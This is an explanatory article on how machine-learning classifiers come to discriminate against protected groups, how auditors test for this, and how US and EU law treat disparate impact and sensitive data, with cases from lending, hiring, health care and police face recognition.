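# Discrimination by machine-learning classifiers: how it arises, how to audit for it, and how to handle protected attributes in data

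## Classifiers, protected attributes and what an audit asks

A classifier is a computer program that assigns a person or an item to one of a small number of categories. Banks use classifiers to decide which loan applicants to lend to. Employers use them to choose which applications a recruiter reads, and hospitals, welfare offices and police forces use them to decide who gets extra care, a payment or a visit. In a machine-learning classifier, a learning algorithm derives the sorting rule from records of past cases, instead of a programmer writing it. Such a program can treat people of different race, sex, age, religion or disability differently, or refuse some groups more often than others without good reason, even when none of those traits is among its inputs. An audit is a structured test for this kind of discrimination. The auditor measures whether the system's decisions or errors differ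 between groups, and writes a report that others can check.

### How a classifier reaches a decision

A bank might use a classifier to decide which individuals to lend to. It holds facts about each applicant, called features, such as income, existing debts and years in their present job. For each past borrower it also holds a label, which records whether they repaid and is what the classifier learns to predict. The learning algorithm fits a formula that links past borrowers' features to their labels. Given a new applicant's features, the formula produces a score, usually a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance of repayment. The bank picks a threshold and lends to everyone who scores above it.

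The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, gives the standard result that when a wrong yes and a wrong no are equally bad, the best rule is to say yes whenever the chance of a positive outcome exceeds one half, because this produces the fewest errors. For lenders, the two mistakes are seldom equally bad. If a repaid loan earns the bank £1 and a default loses it £4, lending to someone whose chance of repaying is p earns p − 4(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.8. The formula produces the score, but a person decides how much risk the bank will accept, and that decision affects who is refused.

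*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that the vendor pymetrics used to screen job applicants. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and appetite for risk, and measurements of how they played became the features. For each client, the company trained a classifier using at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its own database as negative ones. The labels therefore recorded who already worked in the role, which is different from who did the job well. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications were marked "do not recommend", and because a position drew about 2,400 applications, a hiring manager was unlikely to look at those again.

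### Protected attributes and two kinds of discrimination

A protected attribute is a trait on which law or human-rights instruments forbid discrimination; technical papers often call it a sensitive attribute. Race, sex, religion, age and disability are the usual examples, but the list depends on the statute. According to the FDIC's manual for bank examiners, *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers race or colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of one's consumer-credit rights. It does not cover disability, though other US laws do. It also makes an exception for age, which a statistically sound scoring system may use as long as it does not count old age against anyone. An auditor therefore has to know which law governs the decision before choosing which groups to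 compare.

Disparate treatment, which European law calls direct discrimination, means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. For example, a landlord tells a Black caller that a flat has gone, then offers a white caller a viewing an hour later. Disparate impact, or indirect discrimination in Europe, arises when a neutral-looking rule falls harder on a protected group without sufficient justification. A warehouse that hires only people taller than 175 centimetres, for work that shorter people could do equally well, excludes most women without mentioning sex. Proving disparate treatment requires evidence of the reason for a decision, while proving disparate impact requires counting outcomes by group and then arguing about whether the rule is necessary. Not every legal regime forbids both. US federal credit rules dropped disparate impact from 21 July 2026, according to the law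 firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

A case against the student-loan company Earnest shows how the distinction applies to software, and where it becomes unclear. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest fed its model the average default rate among borrowers from the applicant's school. That figure doesn't refer to race, yet the office alleged that it penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest also allegedly ran a "knockout rule" that automatically refused people because of their immigration status. This rule used the trait itself, as in disparate treatment, but immigration status isn't on the federal list, and the FDIC manual allows lenders to consider it. The state still objected, and Earnest agreed to drop both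 practices.

### What an auditor asks, and who does the asking

Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, found that people use the word "audit" for almost any empirical study of an algorithm, including plain accuracy tests and attempts to work out how a program functions. An audit for discrimination is narrower. The auditor may ask whether a decision would change if only the protected attribute changed, which is a question about treatment. Or the auditor may look at the actual decisions and ask whether one group gets fewer favourable ones, or more mistaken ones, than another.

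Auditors can easily skip a more basic question, which is whether the system predicts the right thing at all. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that an audit may certify an unequal policy if it begins after an institution has set the system's objective. Their example is a US health-care algorithm that predicted patients' future costs instead of their medical need. A measure closer to need would have raised the Black share of the patients selected for extra support from 17.7% to 46.5%.

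The choice of auditor matters too. At least three groups have examined pymetrics's models, for example. The company's own researchers pooled its recommendations and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under US employment guidelines. Those guidelines treat a group's selection rate, the share of its members who receive the favourable decision, as a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. An outside team, with funding from pymetrics, inspected seven models and confirmed that the company had constrained them during training to avoid such gaps. Bommasani and colleagues examined the models last, under a data agreement that gave the company no power to edit or veto their work.

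The researchers reproduced the pooled result. The selection rate was 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for white applicants, well within the four-fifths rule. They then analyzed each position separately, because the guidelines apply to each job. Among 772 positions with enough applicants of known race, 10.6% had a gap against Black applicants that violated the rule and was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. By their count, 25.87% of Black candidates' applications went to these positions. As the researchers explain in Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, if a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse work and rarely for finance, the two patterns cancel in the average. The company's reassuring figure was correct for all positions combined, but it hid the gaps at individual positions.

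Unlike these groups, regulators can impose terms. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact, and the settlement requires the company to report regularly on its compliance. Journalists and campaigners also conduct audits, usually from outside and without the audited party's consent. A 2021 New York City law requires employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools. Head and Metaxa report in *AI Auditing*, their 2026 course slides, that very few employers have published one and that many of the published audits lack important demographic data.

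### From flat-hunting to language models

Audits for discrimination were in use before machine-learning classifiers existed. In the 1940s and 1950s, activists sent people out to see how landlords and employers treated them, according to Gaddis (2018) in *Audit Studies*. The first substantial published study came from England in the late 1960s. Parliament had outlawed racial discrimination in public places but not yet in housing or jobs, and the Race Relations Board wanted to know how common it was in those areas. W. W. Daniel and his team doubted that interviews would get honest answers, so they sent applicants in threes, usually a white English person, a white immigrant and a Black person, to ask for the same flat, job or service. The tests consistently found discrimination against the Black and immigrant applicants, and the findings helped bring about the Race Relations Act of 1968.

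A year later two British researchers ran the test by post. They answered 128 job advertisements with 256 written applications, matching British-born white applicants with immigrants and controlling for differences in handwriting. In-person tests dominated for longer in the United States. HUD, the federal housing department, calls the method paired testing, in which two testers present equivalent social and economic circumstances and differ only in the trait being tested. In 1977 the department commissioned 3,264 such tests across 40 metropolitan areas and found that agents discriminated against Black home-seekers in what they told them was available and in how they treated them.

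*Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) reports the best-known postal test. The researchers answered newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, and signalled race only by giving each a very white-sounding or very African American-sounding name. Résumés with white names drew 50% more callbacks, or invitations to interview. Applicants with white names needed to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and those with African American names about 15 (NBER, *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*).

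Researchers began applying the same idea to software in about 2010. Latanya Sweeney searched Google for people's names and in 2013 reported that the advertisements beside Black-sounding names were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed a risk score that US courts used in bail and sentencing, and argued that it treated Black and white defendants unequally. Its reporters compared real scores by race without running an experiment, so their analysis was an audit in the newer, looser sense.

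Researchers now run the résumé test on language models, at a scale no postal study could match. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, had 14 models act as hiring managers and judge 24,024 pairs of candidates each, identical except for a distinctively Black or white name. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, called back white names 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no statistically significant gap. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Vohra and Ravikiran that varied only the names on applications for jobs, loans and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons remained significant after statistical correction, and whether the model was told to rate applicants or rank them made about as much difference as the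 names did. Results for one model under one set of instructions are therefore poor evidence about other models or instructions.

Tests with varied names can detect "differential treatment on the basis of race that disadvantages a racial group", the definition of racial discrimination Gaddis adopts from a US expert panel, because everything but the name is equal within a matched pair. They cannot detect the effect of a school's default rate, which is the same for both members of the pair, and they cannot test the pymetrics models, whose features came from game play. To find disparate impact, an auditor has to count real decisions for each group. Most studies with varied names also stop before the job offer. Vecchione and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 100 hiring studies, of which only 13 followed applicants that far.

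### A lender in numbers

A hypothetical lender has 2,000 applicants from two racial groups, A and B. Its classifier uses income, debts, job history and postcode, and the application form has no question about race.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,200 | 800 |
| Would repay | 900 | 480 |
| – approved | 810 | 384 |
| – refused | 90 | 96 |
| Would not repay | 300 | 320 |
| – approved | 90 | 64 |
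| – refused | 210 | 256 |
| All approved | 900 | 448 |
| Selection rate | 75% | 56% |

The selection rates are 900 ÷ 1,200 = 75% for group A and 448 ÷ 800 = 56% for group B, a gap of 19 percentage points. A real lender could not fill in the whole table, because it learns whether people repay only when it lends to them. It would not know that 186 of the applicants it turned away would have repaid. Statisticians call this problem selective labels.

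The 19-point gap does not establish unlawful discrimination on its own, because the same selection rates could have different causes. Group B applicants may be riskier on average, judged by facts the lender has good reason to use. Or an input like Earnest's school default rate may lower their scores while adding little accuracy.

In the United States, creditors may not ask about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, apart from exceptions such as testing their own compliance, according to the FDIC manual for examiners. A lender's natural defence that it never asks anyone's race is therefore no sign of special care. Leaving race out of the data also doesn't keep it out of the decision, because postcode and many other features carry information about it, and a classifier without the race column can use them to reach nearly the same decisions. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*,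 a course text for Stanford's MS&E 125, calls checking the feature list for protected attributes the easiest check to do and the hardest to defend. The pymetrics models had no demographic inputs either, and the company tried to remove bias from each one before using it.

Not asking people for their protected attributes also removes the data needed to measure gaps between groups. Bommasani and colleagues could measure the gaps in hiring only because 40.2% of the applicants had stated their race. If the invented lender has no record of who belongs to which group, it has only the overall figure of 1,348 approvals out of 2,000, a rate of 67.4%, which doesn't reveal that one group fares 19 points worse than the other.

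## How a classifier comes to discriminate

The gap between groups A and B at the invented lender could have arisen without anyone there intending it. Developers can introduce such a gap when they choose what to predict, collect labels and examples, select inputs or set a threshold. They can then enlarge it by retraining the classifier on the results of its own decisions. An auditor can't tell which of these happened from the size of the gap, and has to work it out from the training data and the design records.

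### Choosing what to predict

Organisations seldom have a record of what they want to predict. A hospital wants to know which patients will need the most care next year, but its most complete records are bills, so its developers train the classifier to predict costs as a proxy for need. If a proxy tracks the real aim less closely for one group than for another, the classifier will disadvantage the first group even if it predicts the proxy perfectly.

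The US health-care algorithm that predicted costs instead of medical need is the best-documented case. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective from a large academic hospital, along with patients' later health records, access that outside researchers rarely get. They compared 6,079 patients who described themselves as Black with 43,539 who described themselves as white, using data from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used one year of a patient's insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict total medical spending the next year. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for a programme of dedicated nurses and extra appointments, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

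At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia. Yet the score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059. Both results can hold because a Black patient generated $1,801 less spending a year than a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest reasons including transport, work and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' attitudes, but do not work out how much each contributes.

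They then trained three new models in the same way, without race as an input, and changed only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients to whom each model gave the highest scores.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
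| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share, to 26.7%, and made predictions of cost somewhat less accurate. The better-known estimate, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until those at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used illnesses recorded during the year being predicted, which no classifier has when it makes its prediction, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label can achieve by itself.

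Doctors corrected little of this. The patients who entered the programme were 19.2% Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from drawing at random among patients with similar scores. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. It and the researchers then tried a label combining health and cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

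An auditor should ask for the exact definition of the label, the alternatives the developers considered, and data on at least one outcome closer to the system's purpose. The auditor should then compare that outcome across groups for people with the same score. An auditor with only the cost data would have approved the hospital's algorithm.

### Labels that record earlier prejudice

A label can also pass on the prejudice of whoever assigned it. Obermeyer and colleagues point to hiring tools that predict past hiring decisions or supervisors' ratings, and to policing tools that predict recorded crime, which depends partly on where the police look. The pymetrics labels may have the same problem, since they recorded who already held a job.

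Suppose a firm employs 100 people from each of two groups, and 60 in each do the job well. A prejudiced supervisor gives good ratings to all 60 good workers in group A but to only 40 of the 60 in group B. A classifier that reproduced the ratings perfectly would pick 60 people from A and 40 from B, and measured against those ratings, it would make no mistakes about either group. Comparing error rates can't expose faulty labels, because the errors are measured against those same labels. An auditor can find the fault only by using a second measure, such as sales or completed work.

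An auditor can usefully ask who assigned the labels, what instructions they followed, and how each group's results vary between assessors. If one supervisor rates group B far lower than other supervisors rate comparable staff, the auditor can start with that supervisor's ratings. New assessors who don't know anyone's group can also re-rate a sample. Repayment data needs the same scrutiny, even though repayment seems like a plain fact. If a lender's staff let customers in group A postpone payments more readily, fewer of those customers will appear in the data as defaulters.

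### Too few examples, or poor ones

Learning algorithms usually minimise the total number of errors, and a small group contributes little to the total. If group A supplies 95% of the examples and group B 5%, a classifier that is wrong about 2% of A and 30% of B has an overall error rate of only 3.4%.

The best-known demonstration is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which reports 2017 tests of three commercial products that label a photographed face as male or female. The researchers first examined two collections of photographs used as benchmarks in the field, and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the first, about 22 of 500 people, which was too few for a reliable error rate. So the researchers built their own benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South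 Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each face one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, and Buolamwini and Gebru grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The table gives the share of each group that the products mislabelled.

| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
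| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Most of this is not visible in the overall figures, and it would not be visible in figures broken down by sex alone or by skin type alone. Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, so its poorer performance on darker faces was almost entirely due to errors on women's faces.

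Portraits from the European parliaments tended to be sharper, so image quality might have explained the gap. The researchers checked this using only the South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and included both lighter and darker faces. Among these, Microsoft's product mislabelled 23.8% of darker women and no one else. Image quality therefore can't account for the whole gap. A shortage of darker-skinned women in the training data probably accounts for some of it, but none of the companies had disclosed what its training data contained, so the researchers could only infer the cause.

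The findings prompted NIST, the US government's standards institute, to start measuring demographic gaps in face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Face recognition is a different task, in which software judges whether two photographs show the same person. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, reported that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. NIST said the test used 18.27 million images.

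Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that the ranking of the best face-recognition algorithms changed in NIST's September 2026 results, but demographic disparities remained. Software that estimates age from a face has shown more progress. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that disparities fell among the newest products companies submitted to NIST.

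An auditor should ask how many people from each group are in the training data and how many are in the test data, counting intersectional groups such as darker-skinned women separately. The number of images is a poor substitute because many of them may show the same few people.

### Inputs that are less informative for one group

A group can be well represented in the data and still be hard to judge from it. Suppose 70 out of every 100 applicants in each of two groups would repay. Applicants in group A have long credit histories, which let the model separate 50 people with a 90% chance of repaying from 50 with a 50% chance. Applicants in group B have almost no credit history, so the model gives all of them the average, 70%. These scores are all correct on average. But a lender with a cut-off of 80% will approve half of group A and nobody in group B, although the two groups repay at the same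 rate.

With a cut-off of 60%, the same lender approves half of group A and all of group B. The weakness in the data is the same, but it now favours group B instead. A reassuring result at one threshold therefore doesn't show what will happen if the lender becomes more cautious.

Buolamwini and Gebru note that default camera settings often expose lighter skin better than darker skin. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists under-exposed dark skin, over-exposed fair skin, and cameras not adjusted for very tall or very short people among the reasons software fails to match two photographs of the same person. Extra training examples can't restore detail that a photograph never captured. Buolamwini and Gebru also point out that classifiers can detect melanoma from photographs as accurately as specialists, but nobody can measure whether that accuracy holds for every skin type unless the images are labelled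 for skin characteristics.

The signs to look for in a group are a higher share of missing values, scores that bunch together, and a poorer ranking of good and bad cases. Auditors should request missing-value rates, score distributions and ranking accuracy for each group, along with a description of how the organisation collected the inputs and with what equipment.

### Proxies, and why deleting the attribute fails

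A proxy is an input that carries information about a protected attribute. Suppose that 90% of group A live in the north of a city and 80% of group B live in the south. A model that uses district as its only input, and approves everyone from the north and no one from the south, will approve 90% of A and 20% of B even though it has no data on anyone's race. Among the invented lender's 2,000 applicants, guessing "A" for every northerner and "B" for every southerner would be correct for 1,720, or 86%.

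A learning algorithm can arrive at this rule without any developer choosing it. As in the lender's table, suppose 75% of group A and 60% of group B would repay. Suppose also that, within each group, northerners and southerners are equally likely to repay. The north contains 1,080 applicants from A and 160 from B, of whom 810 + 96 = 906 would repay, or 73%. The south contains 120 from A and 640 from B, of whom 90 + 384 = 474 would repay, or 62%. If the lender approves anyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying, the rule will be to approve northerners and reject southerners.

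If the lender had kept race in the data, the algorithm would have given the district no weight, and the same cut-off would have approved all of A and none of B. Deleting race reduces the gap in approval rates from 100 percentage points to 70, but the algorithm now uses the district as a proxy for race. As a result, the 120 members of group A who live in the south are refused loans because of their neighbours' race.

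Deleting the postcode as well rarely solves the problem, because weak proxies can identify the group in combination. If 15 yes-or-no facts about a person each match group membership only 65% of the time and are otherwise unrelated, a majority vote among them identifies the group about 89% of the time. Free text is even harder to clean. A name alone shifted the callback rate in most of the language models that Gao, Jiang and Yan tested.

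Deleting the group column can make decisions worse for the group it should protect. For example, a short job history might be a bad sign in group A, where 150 of the 300 applicants with one would repay, but mean little in group B, where 90 of 100 would. A model without the group column gives all 400 the same 60% chance of repaying. A lender with an 80% cut-off then refuses everyone, including 90 people in group B who would have repaid and whom the lender would have approved using a model with the column. Whether a lender may lawfully use the column is a separate matter.

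An organisation that deletes the attribute from all its files, not just from the model's inputs, also hides any disparity that remains. Obermeyer and colleagues could show what the health-care algorithm did only because the hospital's other records included patients' self-reported race.

The auditor's main test for proxies is to try to predict the protected attribute from the system's inputs, using a sample of people whose attribute is known. If the prediction succeeds, the inputs contain information about the attribute, but the classifier may not use it. For each suspicious input, the auditor should also request a measure of how well it predicts the outcome within each group. In the example above, the district doesn't help predict repayment within either group, so the lender would find it hard to defend using it. The lender could more easily justify keeping an input that predicts repayment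 equally well in both groups.

### One threshold for different score distributions

Developers usually apply the same threshold to everyone, but this produces unequal errors when one group's scores run higher or lower than another's for reasons unrelated to the correct answer. In face recognition, the score measures how similar two photographs are. NIST explains that false positives can vary between groups even when the photographs are good, because an algorithm may give higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from one group. More of those pairs then exceed a threshold that works well for everyone else. One possible cause of the higher scores is that the group is under-represented in the training images.

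British police have been using a system with this fault. Officers submit a photograph of an unknown suspect, and the software returns a list of candidates from the custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of that software, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody images, with equal numbers from each combination of sex and three ethnic groups. The volunteer was in the database for 3,513 searches and absent for 3,914, so any match in the second set was false.

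| Threshold | Correct matches, everyone | False matches, white | False matches, Asian | False matches, Black | False matches, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

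A small change in the threshold turns a negligible disparity into a very large one. The averages for Black people also combine very different rates for women and men. At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so the 9.9% is imprecise, with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap.

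Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated false matches, but the software then found 97.9% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91.3% of the white ones and 86.9% of the Black ones. At 0.85, the groups differed little in either false matches or the share of volunteers found. An auditor who requested results only for the threshold in use would not see how these disparities change with the threshold, so the request should cover each group's scores and the error rates at several thresholds.

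In a police search, a false match puts an innocent person on a list of possible suspects. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to mistaken matches as of March 2026. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although footage showed the suspect was not pregnant.

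The choice of setting also depends on what the users want. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed not to have been told about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Auditors should therefore ask for past test results as well as current ones. They should also check which version is running, because the police software dated from 2020 and Cognitec had since updated it several times, according to Biometric Update.

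A better algorithm can make it much easier to choose a threshold. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the product chosen for the Home Office's new matching service made no errors of either kind, for any group, on the same photographs at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981 on its own scale. At 7,727, a far stricter threshold than necessary, a gap returned, with correct match rates of 97.4% for Asian volunteers and 92.5% for Black volunteers. Most of the test photographs were of good quality, however, and the laboratory warns that scores shift with image quality, so the same range may not be safe for a blurred still from a shop camera.

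### Decisions that become training data

Selective labels become a source of discrimination when a lender retrains its classifier on its own loans. The invented lender would have repayment records for 900 applicants from group A and 448 from group B. Group B makes up 40% of the applicants but only 33% of the new training data. The 96 people in group B whom the lender wrongly refused have no label. If the old classifier scored some kind of applicant from group B too low, the new one has few examples that could correct the mistake.

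In policing, decisions about where to patrol affect which crimes get recorded. Imagine two districts with equal crime, where 60 patrols work in one and 40 in the other, and each patrol records one offence a week. The records will show 60 offences a week in the first district and 40 in the second. If the police assign each year's patrols in proportion to these records, the split stays at 60 to 40, and the data appear to confirm it every year. If they instead move ten more patrols each year to the district with more recorded crime, the split becomes 70 to 30, then 80 to 20. In both cases, a classifier trained on these records would accurately predict recorded crime, even though actual crime is equal in the two districts.

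Face searches can feed into the same process. Buolamwini and Gebru cite a year-long investigation covering 100 US police departments, which found that officers were more likely to stop African Americans and run face searches on them than on people of other ethnicities. The National Physical Laboratory calculated who would appear as the top false match if police searched for people in the proportions found in arrest figures, at a match threshold of 0.70. Black women made up about 1% of arrests but 9% of false matches, while white men made up 69% of arrests and 29% of false matches. The test database, unlike a real one, held equal numbers from each group, so the shares would differ in practice. The laboratory did not study what happens after a false match, but any resulting arrest creates a police record, which a later system may use as training data.

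To trace a loop of this kind, an auditor needs the date of each training example, along with the decision and classifier version that produced its label. The auditor should also request the share of each group that has no recorded outcome. A few lenders approve a small random sample of applicants who score below the threshold. Where such a sample exists, it is the most valuable data to request, because it includes outcomes for people the classifier would have refused.

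## What the law forbids, requires and permits

Before asking an organisation for this data, an auditor needs to know whether unintended disparities between groups can be unlawful and whether the auditor may legally hold data on race or religion. Since April 2025 the US federal government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact liability, which covers such disparities, while the European Union has widened the right to use sensitive data to look for bias.

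### The American test for disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids US employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Supreme Court extended it to disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither had much to do with job performance, and both excluded Black applicants and employees more often than white ones. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful even without it.

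In 1989 the court made these cases harder to win by requiring the plaintiff, the person bringing the case, to prove that a practice had no business justification. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress required the employer to prove the justification instead, but still required the plaintiff to identify the specific practice behind the gap. A case now has three steps, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The warehouse that hires only people taller than 175 centimetres illustrates them.

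1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. A woman refused a job would show that the height rule excludes far more women than men.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The warehouse might show that its staff have to reach high shelves.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity, such as giving staff a step to stand on.

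Title VII doesn't define "job related" or "business necessity", and much of the current dispute is about how much proof they demand.

Each step requires different evidence about a classifier. For the first, the auditor has to measure the classifier's own effect in the job at issue. The share of women in the workforce isn't enough, because advertising, interviews and resignations also affect it. The second requires evidence that the scores predict good work, which high accuracy on labels like those of pymetrics would not provide. For the third, someone has to build other models and compare them.

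Neither *Griggs* nor the 1991 Act specifies how large a gap must be to count as a disparate impact. The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, their term for disparate impact. If the invented lender were hiring staff instead of making loans, its rates of 56% and 75% would give an impact ratio of 0.75, below the threshold of 0.8. To reach the threshold, it would have to select 480 people from group B instead of 448.

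The four-fifths figure is a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and in practice, and a larger one may not if it is based on very few people. An employer whose ratio is below four-fifths can still justify its practice. The guidelines cover only employment, so a lender does not meet any standard in credit law by having a ratio of 0.85.

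The guidelines require an employer to validate a selection procedure that has an adverse impact. The employer can show that scores correlate with important parts of the work, that the test samples the work (as a typing test does for a typist), or that the test measures a trait that matters for the job. The guidelines list between 19 and 34 items of essential documentation, depending on the validation method. These files are valuable to an auditor because they contain the employer's own evidence for the second step.

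### The federal withdrawal in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. The Justice Department followed in December by rescinding parts of its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The 2026 changes for credit and employment are the most likely to affect an audit of a classifier.

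The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal credit regulator, rewrote Regulation B, the rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change, compares the two versions. Since 1977 the rule had included an "effects test" modelled on *Griggs*. Under that test, a neutral practice that fell harder on a protected group could break the law unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well with less disparity. Since 21 July 2026 the rule has stated that the Act provides no such test. It makes an exception for neutral criteria that serve as proxies, but only if the lender designed or applied them intending to favour or disfavour people because of a protected characteristic.

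Under the old rule, the hypothetical lender would have struggled to justify using postcode if it worked only as a proxy for race. Under the new rule, a plaintiff also has to show why the lender used it. If the lender reads the audit and keeps using postcode, the plaintiff could cite that as evidence of intent, although the lender may have known about the effect without wanting it.

The bureau justified the change mainly by arguing that the old rule conflicted with the wording of the Act. NCLC replies that Congress expressly modelled the Act on the approach in *Griggs*, and that regulators of both parties had read the Act that way for decades. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to annul the new rule, partly on this ground.

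The change in employment law began on 9 June 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, gave an opinion to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The office concluded that the commission's guidelines, including the Uniform Guidelines, were unconstitutional because they made employers liable for unequal results whether or not those results were likely intentional. In its view, disparate impact is a way to detect hidden intentional discrimination, and Title VII is constitutional only with three limits.

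Under the first limit, which concerns business necessity, an employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose, and courts should presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests and diploma requirements are job-related. The Supreme Court rejected these kinds of requirements in *Griggs*. The office reads *Griggs* as a case with a serious risk of intentional discrimination, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect.

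The office would also require plaintiffs to show, from their first filing onwards, that the practice itself caused the gap. They would have to prove that an alternative works equally well when its cost is taken into account. If people could reasonably disagree about that, the employer would win.

This last limit would matter a lot for classifiers, because a model with a smaller disparity often scores slightly worse on the developer's measure. The result then depends largely on the organisation's stated purpose. If it is allowed to define that purpose as predicting patients' costs, it could dismiss a model trained to predict illness as less effective.

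The opinion still allows statistics as evidence of intent, so an audit that measures gaps between groups has some legal use even under the office's reading. The opinion does not address age discrimination, because the Constitution treats age differently from race.

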